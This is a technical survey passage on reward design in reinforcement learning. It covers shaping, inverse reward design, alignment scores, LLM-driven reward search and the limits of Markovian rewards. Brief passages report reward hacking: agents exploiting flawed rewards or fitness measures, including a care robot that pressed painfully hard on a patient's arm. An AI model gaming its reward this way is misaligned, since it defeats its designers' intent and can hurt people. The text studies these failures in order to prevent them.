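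A potential can even mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a grid with a goal and some lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance. Halfway there, a step towards the goal earns a hint of at most 0.12. A step into the lava ends the run, so the potential jumps from -0.5 to 0 and the agent gets 0.5. Over a whole run, the hints add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has seen little of it. A time limit causes a different problem if it stops a run in an ordinary state, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains and varies from run to run.

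Designers often want to reward a kind of action, but a potential that depends only on the state can't do that. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts one attempt to get around this. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn any Markovian hint into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their own method lets the designer use any hints but shrinks them to zero by the end of training.

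### Learning how far to trust a hint

Gupta and colleagues let the agent's training decide how much weight the hints deserve. Their method, BARFI, starts with a primary reward $r_p$, which measures success at the task, and an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which contains the designer's hints. It blends them into a new reward:

$$r_{\text{blend}} = w_p\,r_p + w_{\text{aux}}\,r_{\text{aux}} + c$$

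BARFI learns the two weights, which can differ from state to state, and a correction $c$, which can also depend on the action. An inner loop trains a policy on the blended reward with an ordinary algorithm. An outer loop measures how well that policy does on the primary reward alone, then adjusts the weights and the correction to improve that result. If following the hints makes the policy do worse on the primary reward, $w_{\text{aux}}$ can fall to zero or below.

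Ignoring the hints completely would also be a valid solution, but it wouldn't help when the primary reward is too rare to learn from. So BARFI chooses the discount factor for the inner level too, with a small penalty for high values. With a low discount factor, a policy can do well only if the blended reward favours good actions almost immediately.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the top score is 500. In MountainCar, it drives an underpowered car up a hill, and the best result was 0.99. Some hints rewarded the actions of a policy known to work. The misleading hints in CartPole rewarded the actions of a bad policy, and those in MountainCar rewarded high speed, which is only loosely related to success.

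| How the agent uses the hints | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, misleading hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, partly misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adds them to the primary reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Uses them as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The 1999 theorem doesn't cover the very poor result for potentials in the last row, because the hints depended on actions. The strange CartPole scores arise because taking the difference between successive hints can turn a reward into a penalty. Suppose the agent gets a hint of 1 for following the advice and $\gamma = 0.99$. If it follows the advice twice in a row, the difference is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, so it receives a small penalty for following good advice. It is also penalised for following bad advice, which happens to help.

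BARFI was the only method that did reasonably well in all four columns. In a grid with 100 points at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square, it learned to penalise the agent for going there. It removes bad hints even when they depend on actions, but it needs more computation. It also relies on the primary reward as its only standard, so an error in that reward would carry over to the policy.

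### Treating the written reward as evidence

Leaving something out of the primary reward is a different mistake, and neither potentials nor BARFI can detect it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward probably leads to good behaviour in those situations, but it is weak evidence of what the designer wants elsewhere.

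In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. After release, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If the robot takes the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava when that is the shortest way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a reward by its weights on features, here the types of ground. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that Alice wrote and $w^*$ the weights she should have written. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average number of times that a robot following $\tilde{w}$ meets each feature on the training maps. They assume that Alice is more likely to write $\tilde{w}$ if it leads to training behaviour that is good by the true weights:

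$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, which corrects for weights that would make any behaviour look good.

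Suppose the robot's training route crosses eight squares of dirt, one of grass and one target. Then $w^\top\tilde\phi = 8w_{\text{dirt}} + w_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{target}} + 0 \times w_{\text{lava}}$. The weight on lava disappears from this sum and from $\tilde{Z}(w)$, because no reward could have led the robot to lava on a map without any. Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, even if she happened to give lava a weight of zero. The robot does learn about grass, because it could have crossed more or less of it.

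Computing $\tilde{Z}(w)$ exactly is impractical because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under another reward. One approximation treats Alice's reward as if she had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that reward produces in training.

Uncertainty about lava doesn't make the robot careful on its own. Suppose the direct route crosses two lava squares, and a detour costs 4 points more in extra dirt. The robot considers lava weights of -5, 0 and +5 equally likely. The lava then adds -10, 0 or +10 to the direct route, for an average of 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each route by the worst of the weights it considers plausible:

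$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a route and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features. The direct route now scores -10 against -4 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

The result depends on which reward counts as zero. If the designer measures every reward relative to one option, that option scores 0 under all the weights, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative is better under every one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured rewards relative to average behaviour on the training maps. They also did better by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking it once for the whole route. They think this is because the robot works from a limited sample of weights, and no single set of weights in it is likely to be pessimistic about every type of ground.

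The same method avoided a form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the ground in training, and Alice's reward used only one of them. On the test maps, one sensor classified some lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still largely avoided lava when Alice's reward was a formula fitted to those measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could reason about it.

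These are small grid worlds, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. The true reward has to be close to a weighted sum of the available features, and the model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic biases. The researchers expect the robot will eventually need to ask her about unfamiliar things.

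The method also assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. It can therefore help with a reward that fails only in new environments, like the Hungry Thirsty rewards that worked until the food and water were far apart. This assumption limits its use against the errors in real driving rewards, because a driving agent already encounters collisions in training. If the collision penalty is too small and the agent crashes often in training, it will infer that its designer accepts those crashes.

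### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

A collision penalty of the wrong size is easier to find by comparing complete runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn that comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some runs, or some mixtures of runs that occur with given probabilities. The reward and discount factor rank the same items by expected return. For each pair of items, the two rankings either agree or disagree, and the coefficient is

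$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which they agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward treats as equal, and $Y_0$ those that only the person does. A coefficient of 1 means that the rankings match, and -1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Take the earlier driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash.

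| Behaviour | Average return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes every time | -50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings order five of them the same way and differ only on the parked car and the car that crashes on one trip in ten. There are no ties, so $\sigma = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The designer can calculate this without training an agent and can see which comparison to examine. Rescaling the reward or adding a potential doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the items in each pair start from the same states.

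A reward can get a perfect score and still be wrong, because the coefficient can't detect an error that none of the ranked items reveal. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 100, the car that crashes on one trip in ten averages -1, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would average $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$ and still beat the parked car, a ranking few people would accept. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ clearly in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from a selection of 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, but that is a small world with only four reward values to set.

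They tested the measure on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other, averaged over three learning algorithms. Participants who saw only the rewards chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficients, they were right 93% of the time, and a chart comparing the rankings raised this to 95%. Participants also found the task less demanding with this extra information, giving an average workload rating of about 2 out of 7 instead of 3.2. They took about half as long with the coefficients, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

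The gain in accuracy is large for such a small study, but the conditions favoured the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues produced the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes, and they didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce a ranking. The study is good evidence that people can't judge a reward by reading its numbers. However, the participants also only chose between rewards that other people had written, so it doesn't show whether the coefficient helps someone write a good reward from scratch.

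### Letting a language model do the trial and error

In automated search, a language model writes the reward function, but the usual cycle of writing, training and revising stays the same. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published the best-known system, Eureka, in 2024. The language model gets a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, measures how well the policies do and keeps the best reward. It then gives the language model a summary of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch.

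*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this search for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Much of the benefit therefore comes from trying many rewards, since a designer who asked for only one could have got either of these.

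*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that nothing forces a generated reward into the potential form, so it doesn't come with the protection that potentials offer. A bonus that the agent can collect at every step may teach it to delay finishing the task, the same failure as in the bicycle example. Giving the bonus only once prevents that, but it can still change which run is best.

Researchers have published many variations on Eureka, usually with their own tasks and settings, which makes the results hard to compare. BIRD, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View*, compares six methods under the same conditions on up to 21 simulated control tasks. Most searches train 40 policies over five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines members of the same group, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods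 consistently beat the rest.

The authors also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- letting the language model see the last four turns of the search
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- scoring each reward by whether its policy succeeds at the task
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most of its own reward during training

Advice on how to write rewards was one of the choices that didn't clearly help. Revision didn't always matter much either. With a budget of 16 rewards, writing them all at once did about as well as spreading them over several rounds on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but it did worst on the other three.

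Some systems try to reject bad rewards before training on them. One such check compares a skilled demonstration with random behaviour and rejects any reward that scores the random behaviour higher. When tested on about 600 rewards, it rejected none. This fits the driving example, where the reward got the easy comparisons right and failed only when comparing staying parked with driving at some risk.

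The search also didn't bring the rewards closer to the ones experts had written for the same tasks. The distance between rewards was measured in a way that ignores potentials, so it counts only differences that can affect the best policy. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, this distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the expert version didn't produce better policies. The search aims to find rewards that train good policies, and many different rewards can do that, so it doesn't need to recover the expert's.

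### The score that guides the search

A search needs a way to tell which policies are good, and any flaw in that method carries over to the reward the search selects. Most of the methods in BIRD choose between rewards using a measure that comes with the benchmark, while RDA uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to rate frames from each run.

The benchmark measures aren't safe to maximise. Maximising them led the search to nine high-scoring humanoid policies that the raters found unnatural. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips, 70 were the lowest possible. The two raters, both authors, knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip.

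The care robot that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm (over 3,000 newtons) is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the raters' impressions. The same benchmark separately measures what patients would prefer, and the policy scored badly on that measure. The search never used it, so the search didn't penalise policies for hurting the patient.

Ratings from a vision-language model have a different weakness, which is that they become less accurate as the search finds better policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, human ratings of how fully a policy had completed its task differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The model's ratings were about as close for weak policies, but differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 for the best ones. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers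 found this problem only when they looked at the clips.

The authors suspect that better search will widen the gap between a high score and natural behaviour unless the score includes naturalness. A language model can write the reward, but someone still has to specify the fitness measure it optimises, and if that measure leaves out pain, the search will favour robots that cause it.

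## Which goals can no ordinary reward function express?

The experts who wrote invalid rewards for Hungry Thirsty could have fixed them by choosing better numbers, since other participants found numbers that worked. But some goals cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, which gives one number for each state and action, when an agent adds up the rewards with a fixed discount factor. How serious this limit is depends on how much the designer expects of the reward and whether the state can include a memory of earlier events.

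### A task that no Markovian reward fits

Abel and colleagues have a precise test for each of the three kinds of task that Alice, their imagined designer, might set.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must be optimal, and every other deterministic policy must have a lower value from the starting state. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each one beats all the unacceptable ones.
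- **An ordering of policies.** Whenever the designer ranks one policy above another, or level with it, their values must agree.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The same must hold for the discounted returns of runs of a fixed length.

One small example fails all three tests under any Markovian reward. Suppose there are two rooms, and an agent starts in room 1. In each room it presses a red or a green button, and either button takes it to the other room. The designer wants it to use a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which colour it uses where. Of the four deterministic policies, only red-green and green-red are acceptable.

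Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for pressing a button in each room. A policy that presses colour $x$ in room 1 and colour $y$ in room 2 has the value

$$V(x,y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

It follows that

$$V(\text{red},\text{green}) + V(\text{green},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{green},\text{green})$$

because each side contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. So no rewards can express this task, whatever the discount factor. The same equation rules out an ordering that puts the two acceptable policies on top. It also applies to trajectories that visit each room once, whose returns are $r_1(x) + \gamma r_2(y)$.

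Suppose the designer also accepts red-red and objects only to green-green. If the three acceptable policies have equal values, the equation gives green-green the same value, so the task fails the strict test. It passes the looser test with a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green. Ignoring discounting, a visit to both rooms then earns 2 under red-red, 1 under each mixed policy and 0 under green-green.

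Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid may walk in any direction but must always keep to the same one. In both tasks, the right action in one place depends on what the agent does in another, but a Markovian reward scores each step separately.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one. It works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, with its occupancy measure supplying the coefficients. Each requirement of the task therefore becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has four steps:

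1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markovian reward does.

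Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be made optimal by improving its action in one state at a time. An unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe on the way, so at least one fringe policy has a value at least as high.

In the two rooms, the fringe policies are red-red and green-green. If the acceptable policies both have value $v$, the values of the fringe policies must add up to at most $2v - 2\varepsilon$. But by the equation above, they add up to $2v$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive.

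The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task's description, but that description can be enormous. An environment with ten states and four actions has $4^{10}$ (more than a million) deterministic policies, and a designer would have to list them all to rank them. Abel and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, if the rewards must come from a finite list such as 0 and 1.

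The designer also has to know the environment. The procedure can search for one reward that works in several environments, but a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and no single reward that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The two-room example is therefore not an isolated case. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

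### Several goals reduce only to a weighted sum

Designers often have more than one goal, which makes the limits of ordinary reward functions easier to recognise. Suppose a taxi company scores three policies for punctuality and safety. The fast policy scores (1, 0), the cautious one (0, 1) and the balanced one (0.5, 0.5). If the company judges each policy by its lower score, the balanced policy wins with 0.5, against 0 for the others.

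Now suppose the company adds the scores with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ instead. The values are

$$V_{\text{fast}} = w_1, \qquad V_{\text{cautious}} = w_2, \qquad V_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}$$

An average can't be larger than both of the numbers it comes from, so no weights can make the balanced policy score higher than both of the others. With equal weights, all three tie. Changing the weights is sometimes enough, as in the earlier taxi example, where the scores were (9, 2) and (5, 5). Doubling the weight on safety gives totals of 13 and 15, so the balanced policy wins. It can win there because no third policy has a high safety score.

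An entirely new reward might rank the balanced policy first, but it would misrank another policy. Suppose a taxi tosses a coin before its first trip, then follows the fast policy on heads and the cautious policy on tails. Its average scores are also 0.5 and 0.5, so the company should rank it level with the balanced policy and above the other two. But under any reward, its expected return is the average of the fast and cautious policies' returns, so it can't beat both. The same problem arises without a coin, because some policy without memory has the same occupancy measure as the coin-tossing taxi.

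Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove the general result that if a single Markovian reward gives the same complete ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. This is because the single reward must give equal expected returns to any two policies that have the same expected return on every original reward. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that preserves all those ties must be a weighted sum of the original expected returns, apart from a constant.

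Apart from special cases, this excludes four common rules:

- maximising the lowest score
- putting the goals in order of priority, with each one only breaking ties in those before it
- counting how many goals reach a required level
- maximising one goal while keeping another above a required level

The special cases are those in which the rule hardly matters. For instance, if punctuality is always the lower score, maximising the lower score means maximising punctuality. The theorem extends a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. If a group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and everyone's preferences follow the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

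### A reward can't change the attitude to risk on its own

Even with a single goal, a designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists explain this caution with a concave utility function, under which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

Markovian rewards cannot always express the same caution. Suppose the value of a run is the square root of the total money earned, and a job pays 100 each time. The first payment is worth $\sqrt{100} = 10$, but the second adds only $\sqrt{200} - 10 \approx 4.1$. If the agent does the same job in the same state both times, a Markovian reward has to be the same for both payments.

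Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical uses. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, the return under one is a rescaled version of the return under the other, possibly with a constant added. Neither change affects choices between gambles, so a designer can't change the agent's attitude to risk by rewriting the reward while keeping the same ranking of outcomes. Markovian rewards therefore can't express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions, including logarithmic and exponential ones.

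The proof considers every sequence of states and actions, even those that the environment makes impossible. If the environment branches like a tree and the agent never returns to an earlier state, each state identifies everything that led to it. The reward for a second payment can then differ from the reward for the first. But the designer would need to know the whole tree, and the reward might not work in any other environment.

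### Goals about what the agent could do

Some goals concern what is possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back.

A designer can write an ordinary reward for this goal in any one environment by working out which states have no way back and penalising the agent for entering them. But no single reward works in every environment. Suppose a robot can enter a storeroom whose door locks behind it. A penalty for entering is right in that building but wrong in an otherwise identical one where the door opens from the inside. The two buildings have the same states and actions, but different transitions are possible in each.

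How easily an agent could reach an unsafe state matters when designers train it in one environment and use it in another. If a simulator makes the agent's movements more reliable than they are in reality, an agent that avoids only unsafe states may pass very close to them. An agent that also avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one would have a margin for error. Skalse and Abate outline, but do not test, a method in which the agent learns a separate estimate of how well it could get back to the start and uses it to adjust its reward.

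### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences Markovian rewards can represent. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of choice under uncertainty.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
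|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Treating some gains in justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Maximising the lower of two average scores |
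| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, with punctuality only to break ties |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories rescales the preference between them by $\gamma$ for that step | Pressing a different colour in each room |

The taxi company breaks independence because it is indifferent between the fast and cautious policies, yet prefers a coin toss between them to the cautious policy alone. Putting safety first breaks continuity because any chance of a less safe outcome, however small, outweighs every gain in punctuality.

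The first four axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number and ranks gambles by their average utility. Rewarding each step by the change in $u$, the method that turned maxima into sums for the three routes, makes these four axioms enough for the reward hypothesis if rewards may depend on the whole history. To get a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add the fifth axiom. If $t$ is a step and $A$ and $B$ are possible continuations, it requires

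$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $t \cdot A$ means the step followed by $A$. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference but never reverse it. In the two rooms, pressing red first makes green the better choice in room 2, while pressing green first makes red better, so no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. When all five axioms hold, utility follows the same recursion as the discounted sum:

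$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If the discount factor can differ from step to step, a reward function can express one kind of risk aversion. Suppose $n$ payments are worth $1 - (1/2)^n$ to the designer, so that each is worth half as much as the one before. Each step with a payment can have a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and every other step a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. Two payments then give a return of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, whenever they arrive. These preferences are a form of exponential utility, which a fixed discount factor rules out.

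### Combining goals with different time preferences

Even a weighted sum of goals causes problems if the goals have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an example about procrastination. Each day, an agent either works or plays. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. Work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

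| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and makes the same choice, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem goes beyond this example. The proof assumes the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Harsanyi's condition about indifference. It also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow are the ones it will have tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum with weights $w_i$. Looking one step ahead multiplies the contribution of each goal by its own discount factor $\gamma_i$, while the combined value has a single discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. If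 the weights stay the same, then

$$w_i\,\gamma_i = w_i\,\gamma_\Sigma \quad \text{for every goal } i$$

and all the discount factors have to be equal. Letting them vary from state to state doesn't help, since they still have to match at every state and action. A household robot that serves two people, one of them more patient than the other, has the same problem.

Letting the weights change solves this problem. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, after one day work's weight falls to 0.9 and play's to 0.5. On the second day, working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while one more day of play is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$. Working is worth more, so the agent keeps to its plan, and it has to remember only one number for each goal.

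This makes the agent consistent but commits it to the preferences it had on the first day. Pitis considers that too rigid if preferences change or if later days belong to later generations, and proposes letting the influence of the original weights fade.

### No alternative is both the most expressive and easy to optimise

If Markovian rewards are too limited, a designer could specify the objective in another form. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of these formalisms and worked out, for every pair, whether one can express every policy ranking that the other can. They found no overall winner among the practical options. Five of them can each express a ranking that the other four cannot:

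- **Long-run average reward** ignores anything that happens only at the start of a run, however bad it was.
- **Linear temporal logic** describes a goal as a formula, such as "eventually reach the charger", and scores a policy by the probability that the formula comes true. Each run counts only as a success or a failure, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order when the environment is deterministic too.
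- **Reward machines** switch between reward functions as events occur, which gives the reward a limited memory.
- **Regularised reinforcement learning** adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for instance to encourage some randomness.
- **A function of the expected return** can express a threshold, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 50% and not caring about anything higher.

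The goal "eventually reach the charger" shows why a limited memory isn't always enough. Suppose that at each step the robot either stays where it is or goes to the charger. If it goes with a probability of 1%, it will get there sooner or later, so the formula gives it a score of 1. If it never goes, the score is 0. Neither a reward machine nor a Markovian reward can reproduce this jump, because with either one, a small enough change in the policy can only change its value slightly.

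Some of the other formalisms are more expressive than all five, but Subramani and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that none of the most expressive ones can be optimised efficiently in general. The definitions give some reason to believe this. An arbitrary function from policies to numbers, for example, has no structure for a learning algorithm to exploit. Another very expressive formalism combines several expected returns in any way the designer likes, but it may need a separate reward function for every possible transition to reach its full expressiveness. With 100 states and four actions, that means 40,000 reward functions.

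### How much do lower demands and memory fix?

A defender of Markovian rewards can reply that designers rarely need a reward to rank every policy. Giving +1 for a policy's own actions and -1 for all others makes any single deterministic policy without memory optimal. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the optimal set exactly when it consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of allowed actions in each state. The same kind of reward then works for the whole set. Markovian rewards still cannot express the task with the two rooms, because both colours would have to be on both lists. They also cannot express goals that need randomness. No Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would earn just as much.

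Including memory in the state (explained in the next section) removes many of the other counterexamples. In the two rooms, the agent needs to remember only the last colour it pressed, and the reward can be 1 for choosing a different one in room 2. Abel and colleagues reply that they take the states as given, and that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. That growth is a serious problem if the agent has to remember everything, but remembering a single colour or a running total is often enough.

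| Goal | Does memory make it expressible? |
|---|---|
| A different colour in each room | Yes, if the state includes the last colour |
| A concave function of each run's return | Yes, if the state includes the return and discounting so far |
| Work and play with different discount factors | Yes, with one number for each goal |
| Maximising the lower of two average scores | No |
| Reaching a goal with at least 50% probability, with no credit for more | No |
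| Safety first, with punctuality only to break ties | Not in general |
| Always being able to return, in any environment | No |

Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help with average scores or probability thresholds, because these are properties of all a policy's runs together, while a reward scores one run at a time. The coin-tossing taxi is therefore still a counterexample. If the company instead cared about the lower of the two scores on each run, a history-dependent reward would be enough. For strict priorities, a very large weight on safety works when there are only finitely many policies to rank, but not when the ranking must cover all policies that can randomise. History doesn't solve the problem of being able to return either, because a record of what the agent did doesn't show what else it could have done.

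Subramani and colleagues ask whether goals that break the axioms are reasonable. The taxi company rates the fast and cautious policies equally, yet prefers to let a coin decide between them. Whether that preference is confused depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how well the taxi serves two different passengers, the company has a good reason to prefer the coin, because it gives each passenger an equal chance.

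## How can an agent optimise something other than the sum of its rewards?

A designer may want an agent to maximise the largest, smallest or average of its rewards instead of their total. Ordinary learning algorithms assume a sum every time they update an estimate. Tang and colleagues change the update to use a different rule for combining the next reward with the estimate of later ones. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary algorithm. They give the agent a memory of its past rewards and replace each reward with the resulting change in the objective's value, so that the new rewards add up to the quantity the designer wants.

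Changing the update takes less computation, but it can lead to the wrong policy when rewards are random or when the best way to finish a run depends on how it began. Giving the agent a memory solves both problems but makes the state larger.

### Working backwards through the rewards

A program can compute many other aggregations one reward at a time, as it does the discounted sum, if it can hold more than one number. Tang and colleagues describe each of them with three parts:

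- an initial value, which the program holds before it has processed any rewards
- an update rule, written $\triangleright$, which combines one more reward with the numbers the program holds
- a final conversion, which turns those numbers into the value the designer cares about

They call the numbers statistics. The program starts with the last reward of a run and works back to the first. For the discounted maximum, it holds a single number $m$, which starts at $-\infty$, and the update is

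$$r \triangleright m = \max(r, \gamma m)$$

This needs no conversion, but the mean does. To compute the mean, the program keeps the number of rewards $n$ and their sum $s$, which both start at 0. Each reward $r$ changes them to $n+1$ and $s+r$, and the conversion is $s/n$. The variance also needs the sum of the squared rewards, $q$, and its conversion is $q/n - (s/n)^2$.

Suppose a run gives the rewards 2, 8 and 5, and $\gamma = 0.9$ for the maximum.

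| Rewards processed so far | Discounted maximum | Length, sum, sum of squares | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-\infty$ | 0, 0, 0 | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 5, 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 8, 5 | max(8, 4.5) = 8 | 2, 13, 89 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| 2, 8, 5 | max(2, 7.2) = 7.2 | 3, 15, 93 | 5 | 6 |

The same scheme works for the minimum, the range (by storing the largest and smallest rewards) and the third-largest reward (by storing the top three). It also works for the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with risk. This ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation, so it can be calculated from the same three numbers as the variance.

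A designer can often choose between several sets of statistics to store. To compute the mean, for example, the program could store the running average instead of the sum. The average never exceeds the largest reward, while a sum over a very long run can grow large enough to cause rounding errors.

### A Bellman equation for statistics

Let $\tau^\pi(s)$ be the statistics of all the rewards that an agent will collect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. Assume for now that nothing happens by chance. The rewards from $s$ are the next reward followed by all the rewards from the next state $s'$. The update rule adds a reward to the front of a sequence in just this way, so

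$$\tau^\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \text{initial value} & \text{if the run ends in } s \\ r(s,\pi(s)) \triangleright \tau^\pi(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

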